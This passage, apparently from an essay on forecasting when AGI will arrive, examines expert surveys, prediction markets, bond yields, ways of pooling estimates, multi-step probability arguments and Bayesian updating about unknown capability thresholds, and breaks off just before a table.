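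For machines that outperform people at every task, respondents put even odds 17 years away (2040) on the first form and 34 years away (2057) on the second. The forms differ in which number the respondent fills in. The gap between them is nearly as large as the 19 years by which the combined estimate moved between surveys, from 2061 in 2016 to 2042 in 2024. One possible reason for the gap is that asking when the chance will reach 90% suggests to respondents that it will. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, and AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

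The change between surveys is more trustworthy than any single date, because each survey used both forms of the question. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years.

AI Impacts next fits each person's three points with a *gamma distribution*, a flexible curve for waiting times with two adjustable parameters. The curve always reaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent the opinion that something may never happen. It also produces dates that the respondent never gave, and these depend on the curve's shape. If a researcher gives 5% within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 25% within 50, the fitted curve reaches 50% after about 120 years, which is 2143 for someone answering in 2023. The 2116 date for full automation was 93 years away, and the fixed-years form covers only 50 years, so that date must depend partly on this kind of extrapolation.

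The last step is to average everyone's probabilities for each year. Suppose one researcher gives a 50% chance by 2035, another by 2045 and a third by 2100. Their probabilities for 2045 might be 80%, 50% and 5%, which average 45%, so the averaged probability reaches 50% somewhat later than the middle researcher's date. The 2047 in the table is the year when the averaged probability reaches 50%, and it may not match the typical respondent's own 50% date.

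Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that fitting and averaging the forecasts both require judgement calls, and he made different ones from Grace and colleagues. When he combines the question about tasks with the one about occupations, the median expert gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 (quoted in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*). Grace and colleagues, using the same survey series, give a 50% chance by 2047. Much of the difference presumably comes from including the answers about occupations.

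### Tasks and occupations

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation better and more cheaply too. Full automation of occupations should therefore arrive no later than machines that outperform people at every task. Yet respondents to the 2023 survey put it 69 years later, and respondents to the 2024 survey put it 56 years later. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a similar gap in the first survey, from 2016, where respondents gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task within 45 years and of full automation within 122 years.

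Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause. They suggest several:

- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- Before answering about all occupations, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last. Going through examples may have made the obstacles more vivid.
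- People may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks.
- Some may have answered about adoption, although both questions told them to consider only feasibility.

None of these shows that the earlier date is better. If people overlook robotics until someone mentions surgeons, the later date reflects more thought. But thinking about particular jobs can also mislead. When respondents named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, and AI has since made some of its fastest progress there.

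The format in which people give a probability can affect their answers even more than the wording of the question. In *FAQ*, her 2025 reply to critics of the surveys, Grace discusses an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues on the chance of human extinction. One group saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and was asked to answer as "1 in X". That group's probabilities were lower by a factor of nearly a million. Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who believes 0.0001% but feels she must write a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Her reply is reasonable for a median of 5%. It also suggests that the date by which respondents see even odds is a safer measure than a very small probability, since rounding up a tiny probability would not produce an answer of 50%.

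### Who answers

The response rate to the AI Impacts surveys has fallen from 21% in 2016 to 17%, 15% and finally 10%. In the latest one, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. With a rate this low, the result depends heavily on whether the people who didn't answer think like those who did. If the 10% who answered gave a 50% chance by 2042 and the rest would have given 35%, the average for the whole field would be 36.5%.

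Grace offers several reasons to think that respondents and non-respondents are similar. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", respondents received $50, and 95% of those who answered the first question finished the survey. She also looked up the backgrounds of people who hadn't replied. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were only 84% as likely as average to take part, and those who took part expected machines to outperform people 11 years earlier than other respondents did. Correcting for this would make the overall forecast earlier.

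Her best check applies to the estimates of extinction risk, and no similar argument covers the dates. People who had hardly thought about the social effects of very capable machines gave the same median risk as everyone else, so the concerned minority can't have produced that result.

The choice of whom to invite creates a bias that reminders and payments can't fix. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences from which it draws names. These staff use the newest models before anyone else. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom drew too heavily on attendees of a conference on AGI, and such people have usually already decided that AGI is worth working on. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that they were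 the largest group, 72 of the 170 respondents, and also the keenest to answer.

A recent poll gives much earlier dates than any AI Impacts survey. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. Of these, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, which makes 66% within five years. The poll defined AGI as performing a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person, which is much easier to meet than AI Impacts' standard of every task at a lower price. The sample was also small, and more than half of the respondents thought AGI still needed a fundamental discovery. Opinion may have moved a long way since December 2024, but the change of definition alone could account for much of the difference.

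### A LEAP question and its critics

In 2025 LEAP gave its panel three scenarios for AI in 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the world they saw. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the average expert's answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the chance of that scenario, which is a different quantity from the one the panel was asked to estimate.

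Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, including titotal, pointed out that the share of experts expected to choose a scenario is not a probability. An expert would answer 23% if she were certain that 23% of her colleagues would choose "rapid", but also if she saw a 23% chance that all of them would and otherwise expected none to. The critics also objected that even the slow scenario described very capable AI. Someone who expected less capable AI would still have to choose it as the best match, so choosing a scenario doesn't mean believing its details.

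The institute accepted the first point and reworded its report and its forum post, *Introducing LEAP*, to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists "will say the state of AI most closely mirrors" the rapid scenario. The older reading still appears elsewhere. For example, a December blog post by Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives the figure as a 23% chance.

It makes sense to ask about the panel's future opinion because nobody can directly measure whether progress was "rapid", and a vote at least gives the institute a result to grade forecasts against. The AGI question in the table is better than the scenario question because it asks whether *more than half* of the panel will agree, which has a yes or no answer and so a real probability. But it still combines a forecast of when AGI will arrive with a forecast of when the panel will recognise it. A panellist who expects AGI in 2035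 but thinks her colleagues will take ten years to admit it should answer 2045.

### Betting on a distant event

A contract on a prediction market pays, say, $1 if an event happens by a stated date. If the price is 40 cents and a trader thinks the true probability is 60%, she can expect to profit by buying, and her purchases push the price up. Prices therefore tend towards the probability estimates of well-informed traders. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) lists two such prices from early 2026: a 40% chance on Kalshi that OpenAI would achieve AGI by 2030, and a 9% chance on Polymarket of AGI by 2027.

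The mechanism is weaker for more distant dates. Suppose the contract is about AGI by the end of 2040, 14 years away, and the trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar in 14 years is then worth 58 cents to her today. At her probability of 60%, a "yes" contract is worth 35 cents to her and a "no" contract 23 cents, so she will buy "yes" only below 35 cents and "no" only if "yes" costs more than 77 cents. Any price in between can last for years without giving her a reason to trade, even though she has a firm opinion.

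An exchange can narrow this range by paying interest on the money it holds. The trader must still trust the exchange to survive until 2040 and to judge fairly whether AGI has arrived. She could sell early if other traders came to share her view, but then she would be betting on their opinions rather than on AGI.

The possibility of catastrophe pushes the price of "yes" down. Suppose the trader again gives AGI a 60% chance, but thinks that in a third of those cases nobody will be left to pay or collect. "Yes" now pays out in 40% of all cases, and so does "no". Even with full interest on her stake, 50 cents looks like a fair price to her, ten points below the probability she gives AGI. A contract that pays out on human extinction would be worthless to its buyer, however likely extinction was. A very good outcome also lowers the price, though by less, because an extra dollar means little to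 someone AI has already made rich.

Metaculus awards points instead of money, so its users don't lose interest on their money while they wait for a question to resolve. But they don't receive points for a question about the 2030s until the 2030s, and until then they have little reason to do more than stay close to the published median.

AI systems are a newer source of forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions and can answer questions that no market covers. But about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that such systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Their record on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence of how well they would predict when AGI will arrive.

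### Interest rates as a forecast

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish found a way round some of these problems in "AGI and the EMH" (2023), an essay named after the efficient-market hypothesis, the claim that prices reflect what traders know. They looked at *real interest rates*, which are interest rates after inflation. In the standard economic model:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ × expected growth

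Here γ measures how quickly extra spending loses value as people get richer. With impatience at 1%, no extinction risk, growth at 2% and γ at 1, the rate is 3%. If people come to expect growth of 10%, they have less reason to save because they will be rich anyway, and the rate rises to 11%. If they instead expect a 3% yearly risk of extinction, they have less reason to save because they may not live to use the money, and the rate rises to 6%. Hopes and fears about AI both raise the rate, so a forecaster doesn't need to know which of them investors hold.

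The effect on a particular bond is easier to see from its price. Suppose a bond normally yields 2% after inflation and makes a single payment when it matures. If buyers see a 20% chance that AI will have made that payment worthless by then, whether through disaster or through enormous wealth, they will pay 20% less for it. The yield rises accordingly:

| Chance that AI makes the payment worthless | Yield on a 10-year bond | Yield on a 30-year bond |
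|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 4.4% |

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that long-term real interest rates were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI within about thirty years. Anyone who expects it sooner can bet that rates will rise. Unlike a contract on AGI, this bet pays off as soon as other investors change their minds, and so before any catastrophe.

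In "Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?" (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined how US bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If each release had made investors take transformative AI more seriously, long-term yields should have risen. Instead, they fell on average for ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected government bonds and corporate bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, this means that investors lowered their expectations of growth or their probability of an extreme outcome, good or bad.

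Prices respond only to surprises, so a very capable model could lower yields if it fell short of the rumours. The result is therefore consistent with investors finding the models impressive in absolute terms. There were also few major releases in those two years, and bond traders were reacting to inflation and central banks at the same time.

Other objections apply to the theory itself. A worker who fears that AI will take her job has a reason to save more, which lowers rates. If the gains go to a few shareholders, most savers can't expect to be rich, so the growth term doesn't apply to them. Money might become more valuable after transformative AI if it could buy something such as a much longer life. Conversely, heavy borrowing to build data centres can raise rates even if the lenders expect only a profitable industry. An investor who is right about AI may also lose money for years on a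 bet against bonds and have to close it before other investors agree with her.

In the table, raising the chance of transformative AI from 5% to 20% changes the 30-year yield by only about 0.6 percentage points, and yields often move that much for reasons unrelated to AI. Low real rates are therefore decent evidence that investors as a group don't give transformative AI a 50% chance within ten years, but they can't be used to tell whether investors give it 5% or 20% over thirty. They also aren't evidence that investors have studied the question, since someone who has never thought about AGI buys bonds at the same price as someone who has dismissed it.

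### Knowledge, incentives and deference

The people who know most about current systems also give some of the earliest dates for human-level AI. Wladawsky-Berger contrasts the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, who predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of such predictions. Company leaders see unreleased models and internal results that survey panelists may not have seen. They also raise money from investors who will pay more if they believe AGI is near.

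A forecast is weaker evidence when the forecaster has an incentive to make it, though it may still be true. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a chief executive would predict AGI within two years if her private evidence supported it, and a 60% chance if it didn't. Her prediction has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which moves a listener from 20% to only 27%. If the company published its internal evidence, that could justify a much larger change. Repeated misses should lower the ratio further. According to TechBullion, Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2025 and then moved the date to 2026.

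Academic researchers have less to gain from an early date, but their expertise is in building AI systems. Grace and colleagues warn that they may lack both forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. Superforecasters have the opposite strengths, and on the LEAP panel the two groups' forecasts ended up only three years apart. This agreement is less reassuring because both groups read the same news and the same charts of AI progress, and some members of each will have adjusted towards other people's published figures.

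A large sample of forecasters improves accuracy much less when they rely on the same sources. If a thousand forecasters make errors with a correlation of 0.5, their average is about as reliable as the average of two independent forecasters. The *Delphi method* is one attempt to limit conformity. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on a study of AI risks in which 272 experts gave anonymous ratings over three rounds and could revise them after reading each other's reasons. Anonymity removes the pressure to agree with a famous colleague, but it can't remove the influence of what the participants had all read beforehand.

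Deference has not produced a consensus. On the LEAP panel, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and the other half to disagreement between experts, so consulting a single expert misses about half of the spread. The researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey seem not to have realised how much they disagreed. Only 10% of those asked thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform people at every task, although individual answers were spread over many decades.

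## Combining several methods into one estimate

A forecaster who tries several methods can get very different probabilities for the same date. For the end of 2036, the record of past attempts gave 2.6% and the worked example on computing power gave 84%. Suppose she also extends a capability trend and gets 90%. Each method uses information that the others leave out, so she may prefer combining them to choosing one.

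She first has to convert all three estimates to the same milestone. Davidson's 2.6% is for software that can do virtually any cognitive task at no more than the human cost. The 84% is for reaching the effective compute that transformative AI requires, and capability trends are usually extrapolated to a narrower milestone, such as the Automated Coder (AC). If the 90% were for AC by 2036, and she thought AC by 2036 had an 80% chance of bringing AGI by then too, the trend would support only 72% for AGI (0.9 × 0.8). The calculations below assume that she has already made these conversions, so 2.6%, 84% and 90% all refer to the same milestone.

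### Averaging probabilities or odds

The *linear average* adds the probabilities and divides by their number:

(2.6% + 84% + 90%) ÷ 3 = 59%

The *geometric mean of odds* turns each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), multiplies the odds together and, for three estimates, takes the cube root. The odds here are 0.0267, 5.25 and 9:

∛(0.0267 × 5.25 × 9) = 1.08, and 1.08 ÷ 2.08 = 52%

The two rules differ most in how they treat extreme estimates. Davidson thought his first-trial probability, f, could reasonably lie anywhere from 1/1000 to 1/100, which changes only the first of the three figures:

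| First-trial probability f | Estimate from the record | Linear average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 60% | 59% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 59% | 52% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 58% | 43% |

The linear average hardly changes, because 0.9% and 5.6% are both close to zero compared with 84%. The geometric mean falls by more than 15 points. That drop would be appropriate if the lower figure reflected strong evidence, but it depends on a choice of f that Davidson considered very uncertain.

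The linear average is the right rule if exactly one of the methods rests on sound assumptions and the forecaster can't tell which. She multiplies the probability each method gives by the chance that it is the sound one, then adds the results. The geometric mean suits a group of people who have each weighed everything they know. If they all then see new evidence and agree that its likelihood ratio is 3, the pooled odds triple too, from 1.08 to 3.24 (76%), whether they pool before or after updating. The linear average gives 81% if the forecaster averages first and then updates, but 66% if she updates the three figures first, unless she also shifts weight towards the methods that made the evidence more probable.

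The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that the geometric mean of odds can break the rules of probability. Suppose AGI must arrive either before 2030, in the 2030s, or after 2039, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives every period 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5%. The results can be rescaled to total 100%, but then the estimate for one period depends on whether anyone asked about the others. Commenters on the post reply that on single yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds has consistently beaten the average of probabilities, though the advantage is small. On about 850 resolved questions, the mean squared error was 0.116 for the geometric mean and 0.122 for the linear average. Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than the choice between the two averages.

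Both rules also always give an answer between the lowest and highest estimates, but the right answer can lie outside that range. In an example from the same post, two experts start at 50%, each finds independent evidence against a claim, and each ends at 25%. Either rule gives 25%. But each expert's evidence is 3 to 1 against the claim, so the combined evidence is 9 to 1 against, and the right answer is 10%.

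Davidson meant the 2.6% as a prior to update. Moving from 2.6% to 52% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 40. If a forecaster can't defend a ratio that large, the average is higher than her evidence supports.

### Epoch AI's weights and double counting

The best-documented attempt to pool AI timelines is a 2023 review by Epoch AI. Eight staff members weighted each forecast by how much they trusted it, and Epoch AI averaged the weights. The review's inputs are now out of date, but it still shows the choices involved in pooling forecasts.

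| Forecast | Kind | Average weight | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | Model | 0.50 | 47% |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | Model | 0.28 | 11% |
| Past shifts to faster economic growth | Model | 0.16 | 8% |
| Rate of important discoveries in AI | Model | 0.03 | 8% |
| Date when computers could emulate a whole brain | Model | 0.03 | 25% |
| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | Judgement | 0.40 | 60% |
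| Metaculus | Judgement | 0.23 | 63% |
| Cotra's personal forecast | Judgement | 0.17 | 60% |
| Karnofsky's personal forecast | Judgement | 0.12 | 44% |
| AI Impacts survey of 2022 | Judgement | 0.08 | 40% |

Epoch AI took a linear average of the models' forecasts because the models start from different assumptions. For the judgement-based forecasts, it used the geometric mean of odds, because each person had presumably considered everything. The combined models gave a 27% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median of 2089, while the combined judgements gave 57% and a median of 2045. Epoch AI cautioned that the forecasts define their milestones differently, so part of the 44-year gap between the medians may come from the definitions rather than from disagreement about AI's progress.

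The staff disagreed widely about the models, with one giving biological anchors a weight of 0.14 and another giving it 0.83. Applying each staff member's weights to the figures in the table gives probabilities from about 16% to 41% by 2050. Epoch AI warned that its combined timelines were even more sensitive to the pooling rule than to the weights, but switching to the geometric mean changes the models' combined 2050 figure by only about five percentage points.

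A reader of Epoch's forum version of the review raised the more basic problem that the forecasts had influenced one another. Cotra and Karnofsky talked to each other, and the forecasters at Metaculus and Samotsvety had taken biological anchors into account. The reader saw a severe "echo chamber effect" and gave more weight to Davidson's approach, which uses little of that shared material. Cotra's personal forecast came from an updated version of her model, so a forecaster who pooled both tables would count that model at least twice.

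The error from double counting depends on how a forecaster combines her sources. Suppose three people start at 10%, read the same report and move to 30%. If she averages their forecasts, she still gets 30%, but the report now has three times the weight of a source that only one person used. If she treats the forecasts as independent evidence and multiplies their likelihood ratios, she gets 86% from a single report.

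The worked example has the first of these problems. The compute estimate and the capability trend both depend on continued growth in effective compute, so they are partly the same argument. If she treats them as a single method, giving the record half the weight and each of them a quarter, the linear average falls from 59% to 45% and the geometric mean of odds from 52% to 30%. Both changes are larger than the 7-point difference between the two rules under equal weights. Treating the two as one method probably goes too far, since the capability trend also rests on direct measurements. But equal weights are no more neutral, because the weight each method gets depends on how many she happened to try.

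### Three extrapolations that agreed

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated the date of AC separately from time horizons, revenue and coding uplift. Kokotajlo wrote that the methods "gave basically the same answer, independently", and he became slightly more confident in his forecast. He also compared real progress with the scenario *AI 2027*. AC would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's speed and in early 2028 at 60%, and he called this another interesting convergence.

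The measurements are partly separate. A company's revenue could have grown quickly while its engineers gained little from AI, and the dates would then probably have differed. But all three methods use the same model, with the same projections of effective compute and of how much AI speeds up research. If effective compute grows more slowly than the model assumes, all three dates are too early.

The same person also chose the inputs to all three. Kokotajlo had to guess the horizon and the revenue that a company will have when it reaches AC, because nobody can measure them. Someone who already expects AC in late 2027 may find guesses that lead to that date more natural. He says he guessed first and calculated afterwards. The group admits in its post that its members may have been "subconsciously biased" towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simpler uplift model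 before setting his uplift inputs. Kokotajlo also chose his doubling time for uplift partly as a concession to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt.

Agreement between methods is much weaker evidence when they share errors. If each method is typically wrong by 18 months and the errors are independent, the average of three is typically wrong by about 10 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically wrong by about 17 months. Kokotajlo's response is still reasonable despite this problem, since he moved his date by only one month, and did so because of the comparison with *AI 2027*. In a stronger test, different people would set the inputs for each method without seeing one another's choices, and write them down before anyone ran the model.

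### Adjusting for what a model leaves out

The group's members adjust the model's output. Lifland moves his dates later because the model may contain undiscovered mistakes and because shortages of training data might slow progress more than the model assumes. He made a similar adjustment to the *AI 2027* model's date, from December 2028 to 2030, and thinks it now looks right. His latest adjustment is smaller because the group has tested the new model more thoroughly.

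Brendan Halstead, the post's third author, thought the model was too confident. He cut its chance of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and its chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The chance of AC between those dates stays at about 20%, so he in effect moved ten points from before 2030 to after 2034. The gap between the two forecasts is wider if AC has not arrived by January 2030. The chance that it arrives in the next five years is then 20 ÷ 30, or about 67%, on the model's figures and 20 ÷ 40, or 50%, on Halstead's.

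Such adjustments are reasonable because a model's probabilities assume that the model is right. Suppose a forecaster thinks the model has an 80% chance of being right, and that AC has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 if the model is wrong. Combining these with the model's 70% gives her an overall probability of 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20%, or 60%, the same as Halstead's. Forecasters also have some reason to adjust towards later dates. If a model predicts a wait of 15 months and is wrong by a factor of two, the true wait is either 7.5 months shorter or 15 months longer. Simple models also tend to leave out steps that take time. The group's own model, for example, once left out the retraining that a better algorithm requires.

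Unknown errors can make a forecast too early or too late. Cotra worried that unforeseen obstacles made her model's near-term dates too early, but its largest known error, in the estimated rate of algorithmic progress, had made them too late.

It is also hard to tell whether an adjustment was the right size. Halstead could also have reached 60% by assuming a 50% chance that the model is right and a 50% chance of AC by 2030 if it is wrong, which is a very different opinion of the model. Lifland's earlier adjustment looks good only by comparison with newer forecasts, because neither December 2028 nor 2030 has arrived. A forecaster who dislikes a model's answer can always blame unknown errors for the difference between that answer and her own opinion.

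An adjustment is easier to debate if the forecaster says what the model leaves out. Halstead put random upper limits on the time between AC and TED-AI because the model omits AI's effect on hardware research. In a quarter of simulations, Halstead also set a minimum of six months, in case some research steps can't be sped up. Other people can dispute either number. The group publishes the model's output beside the adjusted forecast, which at least shows readers how much of the result is judgement. The AI Futures Project replaced these forecasts on 10 November.

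### Multiplying many steps

A forecaster can also produce an extreme answer by breaking one event into many. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, listed ten things that must happen and estimated the chance of each, given that the earlier ones had happened:

| Step, by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people | 40% |
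| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for work equal to one person's | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't delay it past 2043 | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause such a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% |

The product is 0.4%, in large part because the milestone is demanding. It requires AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, on a large scale and at or below the cost of human labor. Without the requirements for robots, mass production and a particular price, the other seven figures would multiply to about 9%. The product is also very sensitive to small errors shared across the steps. Halving the chance of failure at every step raises it to 12%.

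Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, but critics object to how people estimate them. Success at one step is usually evidence that the later ones are easier than they looked. Suppose AI research is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each of five steps has a 90% chance of success if it is easy and 30% if it is hard. Before any step is attempted, each has a 60% chance of success, and multiplying those five chances together gives 8%. The true chance of passing all five is 30%, because each success makes it more likely that the research is easy. The chance of passing the second step rises to 75% once the first has succeeded, and the chance of passing the fifth rises to 89% once the first four have.

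When people estimate the probability of each stage in a sequence, they seldom raise their later estimates enough to account for success in the earlier stages. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 50% chance of passing each of six stages to winning the Republican nomination, or roughly 2% overall. After Trump had passed four of them, those estimates implied a 25% chance of winning, but prediction markets put his chance at 75%.

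Critics also object that some of the steps aren't necessary, because success in one area can make up for failure in another. Very efficient algorithms would reduce the need for new chip factories, and an early lead would leave time to recover from a war. Suppose five independent factors each have an even chance of being above average, and success requires only that their total be above average. The chance of success is about one half, but a forecaster who requires every factor to be above average would estimate it at 1 in 32.

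Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated both objections. They say their figures are conditional, and that they assumed much faster factory building and more war and regulation than they would expect otherwise. They also kept the steps general to avoid excluding other routes. They multiplied a 10% chance of a severe depression by a 50% chance that it would delay AGI past 2043, so they weren't assuming that every depression would cause such a delay. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether AI will speed up research. If AI that falls short of the full definition can do much of the work on algorithms and robots, several of the steps become likely together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that it can quickly do the same for hardware, because physics limits how energy-efficient chips can become.

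Listing routes to AGI instead of obstacles can make the estimate too high. A forecaster who gives ten routes a 10% chance each and treats them as independent gets a 65% chance that at least one works, but the same unforeseen obstacle might block all ten. Forecasters can try both lists and see how much the estimates differ.

She should do this before pooling, because a very small product has a large effect on the geometric mean of odds. If she added the 0.4% as a fourth estimate in the worked example, the linear average would fall from 59% to 44% and the geometric mean from 52% to 21%. The 0.4% covers six more years than the other three estimates, so a matching figure for 2036 would be lower and would pull the geometric mean down further.

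## Updating when nobody knows where the threshold lies

A combined estimate goes out of date when the next model appears, and the forecaster has to decide how far to move it. The waiting time is the remaining distance to a threshold divided by the speed of progress. The threshold is the level of capability, or of an input such as effective compute, at which the milestone would arrive, and the speed is how fast that quantity is rising. The forecaster can have excellent evidence about the speed but almost none about where the threshold lies.

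### Speed and location

Most AI news, such as a record benchmark score, a longer time horizon, a bigger training run or a cheaper chip, shows how far and how quickly AI has advanced, but not how far it still has to go. The corrections to Cotra's model, for example, changed its growth rates but not its anchors, the part that concerns where the threshold lies.

People who use the same measurements can still disagree widely about where the threshold lies. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog about the time horizon AIs would need for the Automated Coder (AC) milestone, one reader suggested that a month at 80% reliability might be enough. Lifland's estimate at the time was 125 years, which is 1,500 times as long, or 10.6 doublings. That gap is larger than three years of measured progress, since METR's 50% horizon rose by about 7.9 doublings between GPT-4 and Mythos Preview. If every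 doubling takes four months, the gap changes the date of AC by 42 months. On the accelerating curve described earlier, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it changes the date by about 19 months.

The arguments about this gap mostly concern how large projects work. The same reader reasoned that a software engineer does at most ten years of engineering in a career, so an AI that is reliable on ten-year tasks already exceeds any person. Another pointed out that good software around a model can divide a project into parts and check each one, which would let an AI with a short horizon finish a long project. A member of the team agreed that this could justify a somewhat lower requirement. According to a third reader, Cotra doubts that dividing projects will fully work, because big-picture judgement is hard to write down and splitting up a complex project is itself a huge job.

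A company could get evidence about where the threshold lies from the models it already has. It could give agents with a 16-hour horizon a month-long project, let an AI manager divide the work, and see what goes wrong. METR ran a small test of this sort when it asked models to design new evaluations, and they produced nothing its staff found useful.

Every forecaster also knows, without any experiment, that AI has reached its present level and the milestone hasn't arrived. This rules out the lowest thresholds, so it always raises the expected threshold. The milestone is now nearer only if AI has advanced by more than the expected threshold has risen.

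### What an advance does to the remaining distance

Suppose three forecasters measure progress in the same units, which could be orders of magnitude of effective compute or doublings of a time horizon. Each expects the threshold to be 6 units away on average, but their priors have different shapes:

- **Uniform.** Every distance from 0 to 12 units is equally likely, and 12 units will certainly be enough.
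- **Exponential.** The chance of reaching the threshold in the next unit is always the same, however far AI has already come.
- **Heavy-tailed.** The threshold is probably close but could be very far away. The chance that it lies more than x units ahead is (6 ÷ (6 + x))², a curve known as a Lomax distribution with shape 2 and scale 6.

AI then advances 3 units and the milestone doesn't arrive. The first forecaster now thinks every distance from 0 to 9 units is equally likely, so she expects 4.5 more. The second still expects 6, just as someone rolling a die until it shows a six expects six more rolls however many she has already made. The third uses the same formula as before, with 9 in place of 6, and expects 9 more. The same advance has reduced the distance the first forecaster expects, left the second's unchanged and increased the third's.

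A simple rule explains the difference:

change in expected distance per unit of advance = (h × m) − 1

Here m is the forecaster's current expected distance to the threshold, and h is the hazard rate per unit of progress rather than per year. The −1 accounts for the unit AI has just covered, and h × m corrects for having ruled out a threshold in that unit. At the start, h is 1/12, 1/6 and 1/3 for the three priors, so the expected distance changes by −½, 0 and +1 per unit of progress.

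None of them is reasoning badly. If current methods work and only need more scale, reaching AGI is like looking for a sentence that you know is in a twelve-page document, where every page you read brings you closer. If those methods lack something whose difficulty nobody can judge, it is more like looking for lost keys. You start with the likeliest places, and if the keys aren't there, you may have left them in another city.

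She can't tell from progress below the threshold which case she is in. The chance of advancing 3 units without arrival was 75% under the uniform prior, 61% under the exponential and 44% under the heavy-tailed one, so the likelihood ratio of the uniform to the heavy-tailed prior is only 1.7. It stays between 1 and 2 for the first ten units. The evidence becomes decisive only near 12 units, by which point the milestone must have arrived if the uniform prior is right.

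A forecaster who gives the three priors equal weight and adjusts the weights by Bayes' rule gets a strange result:

| Advance without arrival | Uniform | Exponential | Heavy-tailed | Equal starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 units | 4.5 | 6 | 9 | 6.1 |
| 6 units | 3 | 6 | 12 | 6.0 |
| 9 units | 1.5 | 6 | 15 | 6.5 |

She expects about six more units at every stage. She has taken all nine units of progress into account, though an outsider might accuse her of ignoring them.

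She could also give a range instead of a single figure. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends this where ignorance matters more than chance. Its example is a die with a star on one side that you have seen and possibly on three that you haven't. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6, and reporting both numbers shows how much you don't know. Similarly, our forecaster could say that the chance of reaching the threshold within the next 3 units is between 25% and 56%. Anyone who has to place a bet will still need one number, but the range shows how much that number depends on the choice of prior.

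### How non-arrival moves the date

The same thing happens when the forecaster works in years. Suppose she thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in each year from 2027 to 2056. Her median is the end of 2041, 15 years after she starts. If five years pass without AGI and she learns nothing else, 25 equally likely years remain. Her median moves two and a half years later, to mid-2044, which is then 12.5 years away instead of 15.

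With an exponential prior and the same starting median, the date would move by the full five years, to the end of 2046. With a heavy-tailed prior of the same shape as before, it would move by about seven years, to early 2049.

On the uniform prior, the forecaster knew from the start that there was a 5 in 6 chance of no AGI in the first five years, in which case her median would move later. The 1 in 6 chance of an early arrival balances this, so her forecast was unbiased, though a critic who sees only the published medians might conclude that she keeps being wrong. Most careful forecasters should expect their dates to move later most of the time, until the milestone arrives.

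Good news about speed can outweigh the slippage. Return to the three priors over distance, and suppose each forecaster expects AI to advance one unit a year. The table gives the expected time of arrival, in years from the start, after AI has covered 3 units:

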